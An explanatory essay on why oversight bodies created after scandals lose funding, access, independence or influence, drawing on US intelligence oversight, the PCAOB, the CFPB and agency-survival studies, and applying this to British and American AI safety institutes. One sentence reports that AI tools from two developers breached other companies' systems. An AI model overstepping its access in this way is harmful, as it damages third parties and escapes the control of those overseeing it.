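# Why oversight bodies created in a crisis weaken over time, and what that means for AI safety institutes

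## What is a crisis-driven oversight body, and what counts as weakening?

An oversight body is a public body whose job is to examine another organisation's conduct and to report on it, approve it or correct it. For centuries, such bodies mostly monitored public money. According to the Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Guide for Parliaments* (2021), they now also cover human rights, the environment and corruption, and their number is still growing in most countries. Some came from slow, deliberate constitutional design. Others are crisis-driven, meaning that a government created them mainly in response to a scandal, a disaster or a sudden alarm.

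Crisis-driven bodies may weaken once the pressure lifts. Weakening is a lasting loss of the resources, access, independence or influence that an oversight body needs to do its job, whether or not the body still exists in law. A year of tight funding or a dispute over documents is ordinary politics, and a body that recovers from it has not weakened.

### Overseers, regulators, auditors and advisers

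Bodies that do "oversight" can have very different powers. The OECD's *Public Integrity Handbook* divides public accountability into answerability and enforcement. Answerability is the duty to provide information, explain and justify. Enforcement is formal action against illegal, incorrect or ineffective conduct. Oversight bodies differ mainly in how much of each they can demand.

A regulator makes or applies rules for a whole class of organisations, inspects them, and can impose sanctions or refuse a licence. An auditor checks whether public bodies spend money lawfully and effectively. National audit offices mostly make recommendations, though some can also enforce financial liabilities. An advisory body gives an opinion, often at a minister's request, and usually has no right to see internal files. An oversight body monitors a particular organisation or programme and has some right to see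 its internal workings, but may have no power to make rules or impose sanctions. These categories overlap in practice. The OECD counts regulators as oversight bodies because they inspect public institutions as well as private firms, and it also includes courts that can strike down an agency's actions.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. It contrasts them with the European Union's AI Office, which also evaluates models but regulates the EU's whole AI market. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) points out that the American road-safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data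 and then prescribes national standards. The US institute can test AI models but can't prescribe standards for them. Five large developers have agreed to give the institute their models before release, but The Next Web notes that the arrangement is voluntary, has no basis in statute and gives the government no power to block a model.

The UK institute is in much the same position. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee complained in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to new models before release. This may change, as *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that ministers tabled in October 2026 to let the government inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. The committee still listed the lack of statutory access as a gap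 in its November report.

An AI safety institute is somewhere between an overseer and an adviser. It fits the definition of an oversight body a little loosely, because it mostly examines a company's products rather than its conduct. But the two overlap, since a finding that a model can help someone break into computer networks is also, in effect, a judgement on the firm about to release it.

### Three American cases

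The United States has three crisis-driven oversight bodies with long enough histories to study. Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, traces two of them to the same scandal.

In late 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had spied on people inside the United States. The investigations that followed, including one by the Senate's Church Committee, uncovered assassination plots, illegal mail opening and files on more than a million citizens. In 1976 the Senate set up an intelligence committee to review the intelligence agencies' programmes and budgets, and the House of Representatives did the same in 1977.

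The same investigations also exposed illegal wiretaps. In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the surveillance court), which rules in secret on government requests to conduct surveillance.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government expanded its surveillance powers, and the commission that investigated the attacks called for a board to protect civil liberties. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the privacy board) in 2004 to review counterterrorism programmes and advise on their effect on privacy.

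Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023 in response to alarm about what the technology might do, rather than to a disaster that had already happened.

### Five things that can decline

"Is the overseer weaker than it was?" is really five questions, and the answers can differ.

| What can decline | What to ask | How it can decline while the rest holds |
|---|---|---|
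| Legal existence | Does a law or government order still provide for the body? | The legislature repeals the statute, and a successor inherits the staff and powers |
| Money and staff | Can the body pay for and fill the posts its work requires? | The budget stays flat while the number of programmes to check doubles |
| Access to information | Does the body see the files, people or systems it needs, early enough to matter? | The agency answers every question, but late and in summary |
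| Independence | Can the body reach and publish a conclusion that powerful people dislike? | The director's next appointment depends on the minister whose department is under review |
| Effect on the overseen | Does the other organisation behave differently because the body exists? | Officials receive each report politely and change nothing |

*Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) opens with the political scientist Bert Rockman's 1984 remark that oversight "is not a single variable". Using new data on the US Congress, the paper concludes that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than earlier scholars had counted. Joel Aberbach's survey of congressional staff, reported by Johnson, found that the most common method of oversight was staff talking to agency personnel, while public hearings came third. A researcher who measures decline by counting only hearings could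 therefore record a collapse in a year when oversight had shifted from hearings to these conversations.

Independence is the hardest of the five to observe, so lawyers tend to look for its preconditions. *Features of oversight bodies*, which covers intelligence oversight, draws on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, where judges have considered how members of a supervisory body are appointed and what legal status they have. It also lists warning signs: no power to issue binding decisions, duties that overlap with the executive's, opaque nominations, and a budget that is part of a ministry's. The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of a government department, so it has shown at least one of these signs from the start.

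A poorly designed oversight body can still have an effect. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein argued that Congress is badly designed for oversight but that its oversight still significantly affects how agencies behave.

### Four ways to weaken

Capture is the process by which an oversight body comes to serve the interests, or share the outlook, of those it oversees, and it does not require bribery. Johnson writes that some members of Congress consider it their duty to argue the case for "their" agencies. In his study of intelligence hearings, he found some legislators who acted as proponents and even protectors of the agencies, and others who cross-examined officials hard. A soft question does not prove capture, because a member may back a programme on its merits. Capture is more likely when a whole committee has stopped asking hard questions.

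Budget cuts are the most visible way to weaken an oversight body. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology for two decades, and the office closed although Congress never repealed the law behind it. A body's budget is also effectively cut when it stays the same while the work grows. Araujo and colleagues recorded a budget of $10 million for the US institute in 2024–25, and ABC News gave the same annual figure in November 2026. Two developers were submitting models to the institute in 2024, and five have now agreed to.

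An overseer loses access when it can no longer see what it needs to see. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), news broke in September 2026 that the White House had asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. That is too short to count as weakening, but it showed that the institute's access depended only on the goodwill of private companies and the tolerance of a foreign government.

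Mandate drift is a gradual change in what a body does, away from the purpose it was created for. Elaine Kamarck, a political scientist, sees it in Congress. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* summarises her view that the number of oversight hearings has fallen quickly and that those that remain increasingly serve to discredit the current president or the last one. Members still hold hearings they call oversight, but they no longer routinely check whether agencies do their jobs. A deliberate change of purpose is not drift. For example, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to help build a British industry of AI testing firms, and they acknowledge that this would need a political decision to widen its remit.

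### Alive on paper

A body can continue to exist legally after losing most of what made it effective, partly because abolishing a body based on statute usually takes a public vote, while leaving a post vacant takes no action. Checking only whether the body still exists would miss this kind of weakening. In November 2026, the US institute still had a legal home in the Commerce Department and its usual budget, but it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office.

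Published reports are also an unreliable measure of an overseer's health, because a low count can result from either poor detection or successful deterrence. The number of violations an overseer reports is roughly the number that occur multiplied by the share it detects. A strong overseer raises that share, but it also deters some violations. Suppose that an agency would break its rules twenty times a year if nobody were watching. An overseer that detects one violation in twenty, and deters none, will report one a year. If the overseer instead detects half of all violations, and the agency responds by cutting them to two a year, it will still report one.

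Interpreting a lack of findings requires looking at a body's resources and methods as well as its results. Deterrence may well explain the lack of findings if the body has enough staff, sees the files and chooses its own checks, but it is a poor explanation if the body has none of these.

A working body that tests products has results to report about every model, good or bad, even when it deters scandals. The US institute's silence is therefore hard to read as success, especially since AI companies were having serious accidents at the time. Rozen (2026) noted in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had just disclosed that their tools had breached other companies' systems. The institute may be passing its results to officials in private, which would still inform the government but leave the public and most of Congress unable to use what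 it learns.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The standard answer to how much checking to expect from a healthy overseer begins with *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). The paper argued that critics who thought Congress neglected oversight were looking for only one kind of it. Most scholars at the time shared the critics' view. One had called oversight "the neglected function", and an internal House study of 1974 concluded that Congress was doing very little of it.

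In police-patrol oversight, the overseer checks routinely on its own initiative. To find and discourage violations of its goals, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do. Fire-alarm oversight starts only when an outsider complains or a scandal breaks. In McCubbins and Schwartz's version, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violating the law's purpose, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

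They argue, roughly, that a legislator would sensibly prefer alarms, so the scarcity of patrols suggests a rational choice rather than neglect. Legislators have little time, and on patrol they would spend most of it on decisions nobody objects to. A patrol also covers only a sample, so it can miss violations that hurt a legislator's own supporters. An alarm brings exactly those cases to the legislator's attention, and the complainant does much of the work of finding them. Laws often state their goals vaguely, and a complaint helps show what would count as a violation. Legislators can also win credit for putting right a wrong that a voter has noticed. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) similarly argue that committee chairs can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents.

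Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, accept the core of this argument. They agree that passive reliance on alarms need not mean Congress has abdicated, and that an agency that expects an alarm may behave better in advance. But they add two problems from later work in game theory. First, people who raise alarms have their own interests, so a client complains when an agency wrongly refuses a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one. Second, someone with extreme views may raise the alarm so often that the overseer stops listening. McCubbins returned to the subject a decade later in *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994), which observed that scholars who equated delegation with abdication assumed bureaucrats would use their expertise to mislead legislators, while more optimistic scholars assumed oversight was enough to stop them.

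Researchers also disagree about which kind is more common. McCubbins and Schwartz found mostly fire alarms. Aberbach's data on domestic policy suggested that police patrols had since become more common, which he attributed to a public that had grown disenchanted with government and wanted existing programmes fixed. Kamarck thinks the patrols have almost disappeared.

The case for alarms assumes that someone has installed them. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) uses "fire-alarm" for whatever Congress does when something goes badly wrong in the executive branch. Most people now use the phrase that way, but a legislature that just waits for newspapers to report a problem is not doing what McCubbins and Schwartz described. Alarms also require that people can tell when a decision has hurt them. A farmer knows when an agency has refused a subsidy, but the target of a secret wiretap normally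 doesn't know about it and so cannot complain. In 1974 the press raised the alarm, years after many of the abuses began. Congress then created committees and a court, largely to put a standing patrol where no ordinary alarm could work.

AI developers are less secretive than intelligence agencies, and outsiders can study a model once it is on sale, but it is much harder to see what happens inside the company before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain lacked enough of both kinds of oversight. It has no mandatory incident reporting and inadequate protection for whistleblowers, both of which would help alert overseers to problems. It also lacks a legal right to examine the models, so an institute can inspect only what the companies allow.

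## Why would oversight fade after the crisis passes?

A scandal gives politicians a strong reason to create an oversight body, but no lasting reason to support it. Researchers disagree about what usually happens next. Some think the body's supporters lose interest or its opponents gradually weaken it. Others think it deteriorates with age or was weak from the start. A few doubt that oversight normally fades. Much of the evidence comes from financial regulation, where crises are frequent and well documented. The comparison with other oversight bodies is imperfect, because financial regulators have powers that most of them lack, and banks can lobby more openly than spy agencies can.

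### Public attention falls

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay about the sudden popularity of environmental causes, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first, only specialists take much interest in a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the government can fix the problem quickly. They gradually learn how much money a fix would take, or how much they would have to change their own lives. Some get discouraged, some feel threatened by the remedy, and some get bored. Attention moves to a newer issue, and the old one enters a long "post-problem" stage with occasional revivals of interest. Downs thought that institutions created during the burst of enthusiasm usually outlive it.

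If Downs is right, an oversight body weakens mainly through neglect. A senator who defends its budget gets on the evening news a year after the scandal, but not six years after. Posts stay empty because filling them wins no votes, and the agency under review learns that it can answer the body's letters slowly. The next scandal should bring a recovery, at least for a while. Johnson's "shock theory" of intelligence oversight describes a similar cycle.

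Governments do seem to create organisations when the public is worried. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the cycle in the structure of the US government. It recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak. Peters and Hogwood could compare the peaks in twelve areas with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of these areas, and one decade later in another four.

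The record after the peaks fits less easily with neglect. In the areas where Peters and Hogwood could make the comparison, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Governments kept reorganising what they had built, and over the whole period replacements outnumbered abolitions by about three to one. In commerce, which peaked during the New Deal, replacements rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. But these figures count only reorganisations, so they miss bodies that slowly lose staff and influence, and they don't show whether a replacement was stronger or weaker than the original.

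### Concentrated costs and scattered benefits

Fading public attention does more damage to an oversight body when its opponents are still paying attention. The economist Mancur Olson explained why they usually are in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups with a lot at stake organise easily, while large groups with little at stake per person mostly fail to, even when their combined stake is bigger.

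A hypothetical rule might cost five firms $200 million each and give 100 million people $20 each, for a net gain to society of $1 billion. If a lobbying campaign would raise the chance of repeal by ten percentage points, it would be worth up to $20 million to each firm, or $100 million to all five. A citizen who wants to keep the rule has $20 at stake, and one letter to Congress will hardly change the odds. Even if the letter cut the chance of repeal by one in a million, it would be worth 0.002 cents to its writer.

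The beneficiaries could match the firms' $100 million if each gave a dollar. But each keeps the $20 whether or not they give, so most will leave the giving to others. The five firms face the same temptation, but each can easily see whether the other four have contributed.

Lobbying budgets are consistent with this logic. The financial sector spent $2.7 billion lobbying the federal government in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis, according to the commission that investigated the crisis (cited in Born, 2013). Spending on that scale shows that the industry had a strong motive and the means to organise, though it doesn't show how much influence the money bought.

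The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek out regulation, because a government that can restrict an industry can also shield it from competitors. An agency created this way would serve the industry from the start, so it would have no early period of vigorous oversight to fade from.

Olson's logic makes it puzzling that strict rules ever pass. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, suggests an answer in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*. He argues that a crisis brings out "political entrepreneurs", who take on the cost of organising the public. Once the anger subsides, the better-organised side regains its advantage.

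The same imbalance can exist when the overseen organisation is part of the government. An intelligence agency deals with its overseers constantly, while most voters rarely think about either. The political scientist Amy Zegart has made the related argument that legislators gain few votes by overseeing intelligence well.

### The regulatory sine curve

Coffee combines falling attention with Olson's logic in what he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". In his account, a crisis produces a reform law, regulators implement and enforce it half-heartedly, and the legislature eventually starts to cut it back.

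His evidence comes mainly from two American laws. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (the audit board) to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. In 2004 the board required auditors to examine each company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. Companies were immediately hostile, according to Coffee (2018) in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*. The board soon relaxed the rule for smaller companies, and in 2012 Congress exempted a class of "emerging growth companies". Coffee accepts that the original rule cost small companies too much, so these changes may equally have been sensible corrections. But political pressure extended beyond this rule, and *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of more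 than 120 studies of the Act, describes fierce and relentless attacks on the Act in elections and legislative debates.

Coffee has a stronger example in the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. One section required regulators to curb bonuses that encouraged bankers to take dangerous risks. A 2011 draft rule would have made large banks delay part of their top executives' bonuses, but it let each bank's board decide which other employees could cause serious losses. Regulators never adopted even that draft, or a second version from 2016 that was tougher in some respects and softer in others, and the first Trump administration shelved the project. Most of this happened under President Obama, who had signed the law, so a change of party can't explain all of it.

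Other parts of the law took effect but were later cut back. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, which released about two dozen banks. Coffee thinks the first figure was probably too low and the second may be too high. Countrywide, the largest sub-prime mortgage lender before the crisis, had assets in the newly exempt range, as did Silicon Valley Bank when it failed in 2023. Enforcement also fell. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, brought 15 new actions against public companies in the first half of 2018, 67% fewer than a year earlier. Half a year is too short to establish a trend, but the drop fits the decline Coffee expected.

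Coffee's best evidence about causes is his comparison with Europe. By 2018 the European Union had arguably done less than the United States to stop one bank's failure from bringing down others, but it had also undone much less. Coffee tentatively suggests that this is because a single American party can take control of Congress and reverse earlier reforms, whereas no party operates across the whole EU. Lobbyists who win over one national government, such as France's, still have to win over Brussels. He also allows that Brexit may have distracted European politicians, or that their retreat may not have started yet.

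The curve doesn't predict how soon oversight will fade. American securities laws from the 1930s lasted about half a century with little change, while Dodd-Frank stayed strong for a few years at most. Industry was better organised than the public in both periods, so Olson's logic alone can't explain the difference. Coffee adds that the crash of 1929 had more vivid villains, and that after 2008 banks could promise easier lending if Congress relaxed the rules. This is plausible, but the theory is hard to prove wrong if it allows for decline after either five years or fifty.

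Coffee's oldest example also fits his theory badly. Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which banned companies without a royal charter from issuing shares, in June 1720, months before the South Sea Company collapsed, but Coffee presents it as Parliament's angry response to the collapse. He himself notes that the company supported the Act to keep out competitors, which is closer to Stigler's theory than to his own.

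### Youth and old age

The political scientist Marver Bernstein attributed much of the decline to changes inside the oversight body. His book *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) described a life cycle shared by American regulatory commissions. Reformers campaign for years before a crisis produces a law, which is often a vague compromise. The young commission is combative but inexperienced, and it faces an industry with better lawyers. As it matures, its political supporters move on, and its staff come to rely on precedent and routine and to value a quiet relationship with the industry. In old age the commission mostly protects existing firms, its backlog grows, and Congress sees little reason to give it more money. It is likely to become active again only after a new scandal.

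Bernstein's cycle implies that a body's condition should depend heavily on its age, whichever party is in power. Some agencies don't follow this pattern. The Federal Trade Commission, founded in 1914, became much more aggressive in the 1970s, after critics such as the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader attacked it as ineffective. Bernstein could call this a new cycle, but if a new cycle can start at any time, a commission's age is little help in predicting its condition.

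### How capture works

The last phase of Bernstein's cycle is an early description of capture. The simplest mechanism is the prospect of a job in the industry. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Wilmarth (2013) argues that officials who oppose Wall Street lose the chance of well-paid work there later. Coffee adds that the lobbyists who visit a regulator will often be former regulators, friendly and well informed. But the prospect of an industry job can also make an ambitious official tougher, to show expertise that a future employer will pay for. And an overseer that banned its staff from ever working in the industry would struggle to hire experts.

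Overseers also depend on the organizations they oversee for information. An inspector needs documents, data and someone to explain them, and people provide these faster when they expect fair treatment. After a harsh report, the next request may take longer. AI safety institutes are especially exposed to this pressure because developers give them access to unreleased models voluntarily.

Wilmarth calls the subtlest mechanism "cognitive capture". People who have worked in the same places and talk every week tend to share assumptions. His example is the belief, common in Washington even after 2008, that the largest banks are safer than small specialised ones and that strict rules would only help foreign competitors. An official who holds that view will go easy on large banks even without a bribe or job offer.

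Capture of this kind looks much like honest persuasion, so it is easy to allege and hard to prove. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think scholars often make the accusation too quickly. They want anyone who alleges capture to say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted. They also want evidence that the industry intended this shift and plausibly caused a good part of it. Lax enforcement alone is weak evidence, because a small budget or an honest mistake could also produce it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good.

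The failed rule on bankers' bonuses comes close to meeting their standard. Congress had stated the public interest in the law, the 2011 draft left banks wide discretion, and Coffee describes the industry's resistance at each stage. It is less certain that this resistance caused the rule to fail. Six agencies shared the job of writing the rule, which could have caused years of delay by itself. The banks also had a serious argument that traders would leave for unregulated hedge funds, and Coffee says many did.

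### Weak from the start

An oversight body that seems to fade may have been weak from the start. Terry Moe, a political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that a new agency's opponents help to design it. Its supporters rarely have enough votes to ignore them, so they compromise, and the opponents ask for features meant to make the agency fail, such as divided authority, slow procedures, and plenty of openings for lawsuits. The supporters also weaken the agency by restricting it with detailed rules, because they know their opponents may run it one day.

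Zegart applied a version of this argument to national security in *Flawed by Design* (1999). Interest groups matter less there, and the main opponents are existing agencies that stand to lose power. When Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency in 1947, the military services wanted to protect their own intelligence units. The new agency was supposed to coordinate American intelligence, but it had little power to make other agencies cooperate. Zegart thinks early choices like this are very hard to reverse.

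An oversight body can seem to weaken over time when its legal powers were weak from the start. During a scandal, it can get documents from the agency it oversees because a refusal would make headlines. Once the headlines stop, the agency can refuse more safely because the overseer never had the legal power to compel it.

Opponents don't always get the weak agency that Moe would expect. Dodd-Frank also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the House first planned as a commission with several members, funded partly by Congress. Republicans objected to the cost of a new agency, so the Senate placed the bureau inside the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Their objection helped make the bureau more independent, because the Federal Reserve funds it without an annual vote in Congress.

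### Are crisis laws worth keeping?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2014) that Congress passes major financial laws only in a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong. In its hurry, it adopts ready-made proposals that don't fit the problem well. The resulting laws contain mistakes, which American checks and balances make hard to correct. If she is right, when a crisis law loses some of its force, that may be an overdue correction.

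The consumer bureau is one of her main examples. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed something like it in 2007, before the crisis. The longer article that the Obama administration later cited as the source for the bureau was mostly about credit cards, which Romano says played no part in the crash. So the crisis was an opportunity to create the bureau rather than the original reason for it. The bureau may still have been a good idea, since sound proposals can also take years to be adopted.

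Romano wants crisis laws to expire unless Congress reviews and renews them. She thinks companies would lobby less fiercely at the start if they knew Congress would reconsider the law later with better evidence. But if Olson is right, that review would take place after the public had lost interest, while companies were still paying attention. Coffee agrees that reform laws often contain flaws, but replies that these usually disappear quickly in the second half of his cycle. He worries more that the useful parts will disappear with them.

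The deadlines regulators missed under Dodd-Frank can be read as evidence of industry pressure or of flaws in the law itself. By June 2013 regulators had missed 175 (63%) of the 279 deadlines that had passed, according to Wilmarth, who puts most of the blame on the industry's lobbying, lawsuits and allies in Congress. By Romano's count, the share was down to 45% of 280 a year later, presumably because regulators had finished some rules late. Romano agrees that lobbying slowed the work, but she also suggests that if regulators can't write a rule in several years, Congress may have asked for the wrong rule.

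The dispute over Sarbanes-Oxley has lasted more than two decades. At a House hearing in June 2025, Cunningham (2025) said the Act had been a prompt and effective response to scandal but had since "ossified" into costly box-ticking. Coates (2025) defended the Act at the same hearing, pointing out that Congress created the audit board because the accounting profession had failed to police itself.

Awrey and Judge argue that financial rules stop working as markets change, because finance is complex and regulators can know only so much about it. This can happen without lobbying or hasty legislation. An overseer could become less effective in this way even with a steady budget and no opponents, and the risk seems at least as great for anyone overseeing a technology that changes every few months.

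### Do scandals leave oversight stronger?

Romano's argument leads to a very different prediction from Coffee's. If crisis laws are hard to repeal and each new crisis adds another, regulation should pile up in what she calls a one-way ratchet. The economist Robert Higgs argued similarly in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government as a whole grows in an emergency and shrinks afterwards, but not to its former size. For oversight, this would mean that each scandal leaves overseers with more power than before. Romano thinks the accumulated rules work less and less well, though, so she wouldn't call the result stronger oversight.

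Recent events fit both predictions to some extent. CFO Brew's *House Republicans advance measure to eliminate PCAOB* (2025) reports that a committee voted 30–22, along party lines, to abolish the audit board and give its work to the SEC. The board survived, which fits the ratchet prediction. But the SEC has since removed four of the board's five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reports that the board also decided to shrink its workforce. The SEC approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the board, 9.4% less than the previous year's, according to Ho's *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026).

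The consumer bureau's experience is more extreme. In 2014 Romano thought Congress was unlikely to restructure it unless there was another crisis or Republicans won the presidency and both chambers. Republicans won all three in 2016 and again in 2024. Coffee described the bureau as in a "deep freeze" by 2018, and the second Trump administration later tried to dismiss nearly two-thirds of its staff. An appeals court blocked the dismissals (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). A later agreement with the staff union put the layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). The bureau's independence from Congress's budget process had not protected it from the person running it. Its acting director, Russell Vought, told a House panel that it shouldn't "exist in its current form"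 (Law360, *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*).

Romano and Coffee are partly measuring different things. Her ratchet concerns laws, which have mostly survived, while his curve also covers implementation and enforcement, which can weaken even if the law doesn't change. They also use different starting points. Coffee agrees that the remaining bank rules are better than those before Dodd-Frank. If an overseer's strength rises from 2 to 10 on an imaginary scale and then settles at 6, it is weaker than at its peak but still three times as strong as before the scandal.

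### What would tell the explanations apart?

Most of these theories can explain a decline, so observing one does little to show which theory is right. It helps more to know when the decline began, who wanted it, and what the body could do at its strongest.

| Observation | Explanation it favours | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The body loses ground as news coverage falls, with no campaign against it | Falling attention | Organised opposition |
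| The overseen organisation asks for specific cuts and gets them | Concentrated interests, and possibly capture | Simple neglect |
| Bodies decline at similar ages under different governments | Bernstein's life cycle | Changes in political control |
| The body lacked key powers on its first day | Weakness by design | A fall from early strength |
| Cuts remove the rules that independent studies found wasteful and leave the rest | Romano's view of crisis laws | Coffee's sine curve |
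| After each scandal the body settles at a higher level than before | The ratchet | A full return to the old level |

The audit board and the consumer bureau provide a rough test of the third row. Both came under severe pressure in 2025, soon after a new president took office, when the laws that created them were 23 and 15 years old. Bernstein's cycle doesn't explain why bodies of such different ages would suffer at the same moment, and public attention to Enron had disappeared long before. A change in who held power fits the timing better, and Coffee's comparison with Europe points to the same kind of cause. This doesn't show that the industries were behind the cuts. A party-line vote to abolish the audit board is not evidence that accounting firms wanted it gone, and Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture without such evidence.

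## How often are government bodies abolished or hollowed out?

The audit board and the consumer bureau both came under pressure when a new president took office, but two cases can't show how common that is. Political scientists have tracked hundreds of government bodies and recorded how many were abolished, at what age and under which party. Much less is known about bodies that survive in a weakened state.

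### The chance of dying in a given year

Most of these studies estimate a termination hazard, which is the chance that a government will abolish a body in the next year, given that the body has survived so far. Suppose the hazard is a constant 5% a year. Of 100 new bodies, 95 survive the first year. The government abolishes 5% of those 95 in the second year, which leaves about 90. The share that survives *t* years is 0.95<sup>*t*</sup>, so about 60% of the bodies survive ten years and 36% survive twenty. Half are gone in less than fourteen years.

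Counting how many bodies were abolished can mislead because older bodies have had more time to be abolished. An agency that Congress created in 1995 and that still existed in 1997 had survived only two years, which is little evidence of durability. Hazard models count those two years as survival without assuming how much longer the agency lasted.

### American agencies since 1946

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 251 of the 426 administrative agencies that the United States created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by the end of 1997. Scholars had long assumed that government agencies almost never die. Lewis took his list from the government's official manual, which includes abolished agencies in an appendix, and left out bodies that only gave advice.

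The article's abstract gives the death rate as 62%, which is probably a slip, because 251 out of 426 is 59%. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a summary published in The Wilson Quarterly at the time, gives 59%. Lewis also wrote that 38% of the agencies still existed, but his own counts imply 41%. In a later article, he used a slightly corrected list, with 250 deaths among 423 agencies, and gave the rate as 59%.

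Lewis then estimated how an agency's hazard changed with the politics of each year, allowing for war, unemployment and several features of the agency. The hazard was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the one under whom the agency began. In the 5% example, that would raise the annual risk to about 8.4%. If such a president served for four of an agency's first ten years, its chance of surviving the decade would fall from 60% to 52%.

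Agencies were also about twice as likely to be abolished in years when one party held both Congress and the presidency, presumably because an agency's defenders then controlled neither and could not block the abolition. The risk was highest when one party had full control at an agency's creation and the other party had full control later. Lewis put the risk in that case at 236% higher than under a divided government with a friendly president. He seems to have added the separate percentages, but effects in this kind of model multiply, and multiplying his published coefficients gives nearly five times the risk.

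His explanation is that people who fail to prevent an agency's creation try to destroy it once they gain power, which fits what happened to the audit board and the consumer bureau. He found much the same pattern when he replaced party labels with scores for how liberal or conservative the president and the typical House member were. But neither the labels nor the scores show whether anyone had opposed a particular agency.

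### Do insulated agencies last longer?

Congress can design an agency to limit the president's influence over it. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, asked whether agencies protected this way live longer. For each of these design features, he estimated the chance that an agency with it would survive for fifty years.

| Feature | Estimated chance of surviving fifty years |
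|---|---|
| The agency's budget request bypasses normal White House review | Close to 60%, against 20% for other agencies |
| The law limits how many of its leaders may come from one party | More than twice that of other agencies |
| Congress created the agency by statute | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than for agencies created by executive action |
| Its leaders serve fixed terms | About 35%, against 25% |
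| It does regulatory work | About 48%, against 25% |

Some of these estimates are shaky. Only 23 agencies had party-balance rules, and only 39 bypassed budget review. The result for fixed terms is the weakest and is not statistically significant at the usual level. Few agencies in the data were created early enough to reach fifty by 1997, so the fifty-year figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve Lewis fitted to younger ones.

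Agencies with a single head were about three times as likely to survive fifty years as agencies run by a commission. This result is less encouraging for oversight bodies, many of which are boards. Lewis suggests that commissions are easier targets because critics see them as slow and inefficient. Commissions with fixed terms and party-balance rules did much better.

One reason protected agencies last longer is that they are harder to abolish. A president can undo an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute. Lewis thinks protected agencies also last because Congress has less reason to get rid of them. Presidents' views vary a lot from one to the next, while the views of the typical member of Congress change slowly, so an agency shielded from the president will tend to stay close to what Congress wants. He points out that agencies with party-balance rules lasted longer,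 even though those rules don't make abolition legally harder. However, he had no direct measure of what the agencies did, so he had to assume that the protected ones followed Congress's wishes more closely.

### Why the risk might rise and then fall

Theories differ on how an agency's risk of abolition changes with age. Anthony Downs argued in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that agencies are most vulnerable at birth and become safer as they build ties with the groups they serve. Terry Moe's work on agency design suggests that the risk grows with age, because an agency's creators are strongest at the start and their coalition later breaks up. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) proposes that the risk starts low, rises to a peak and then falls, because politicians need time to learn what kind of agency they have created.

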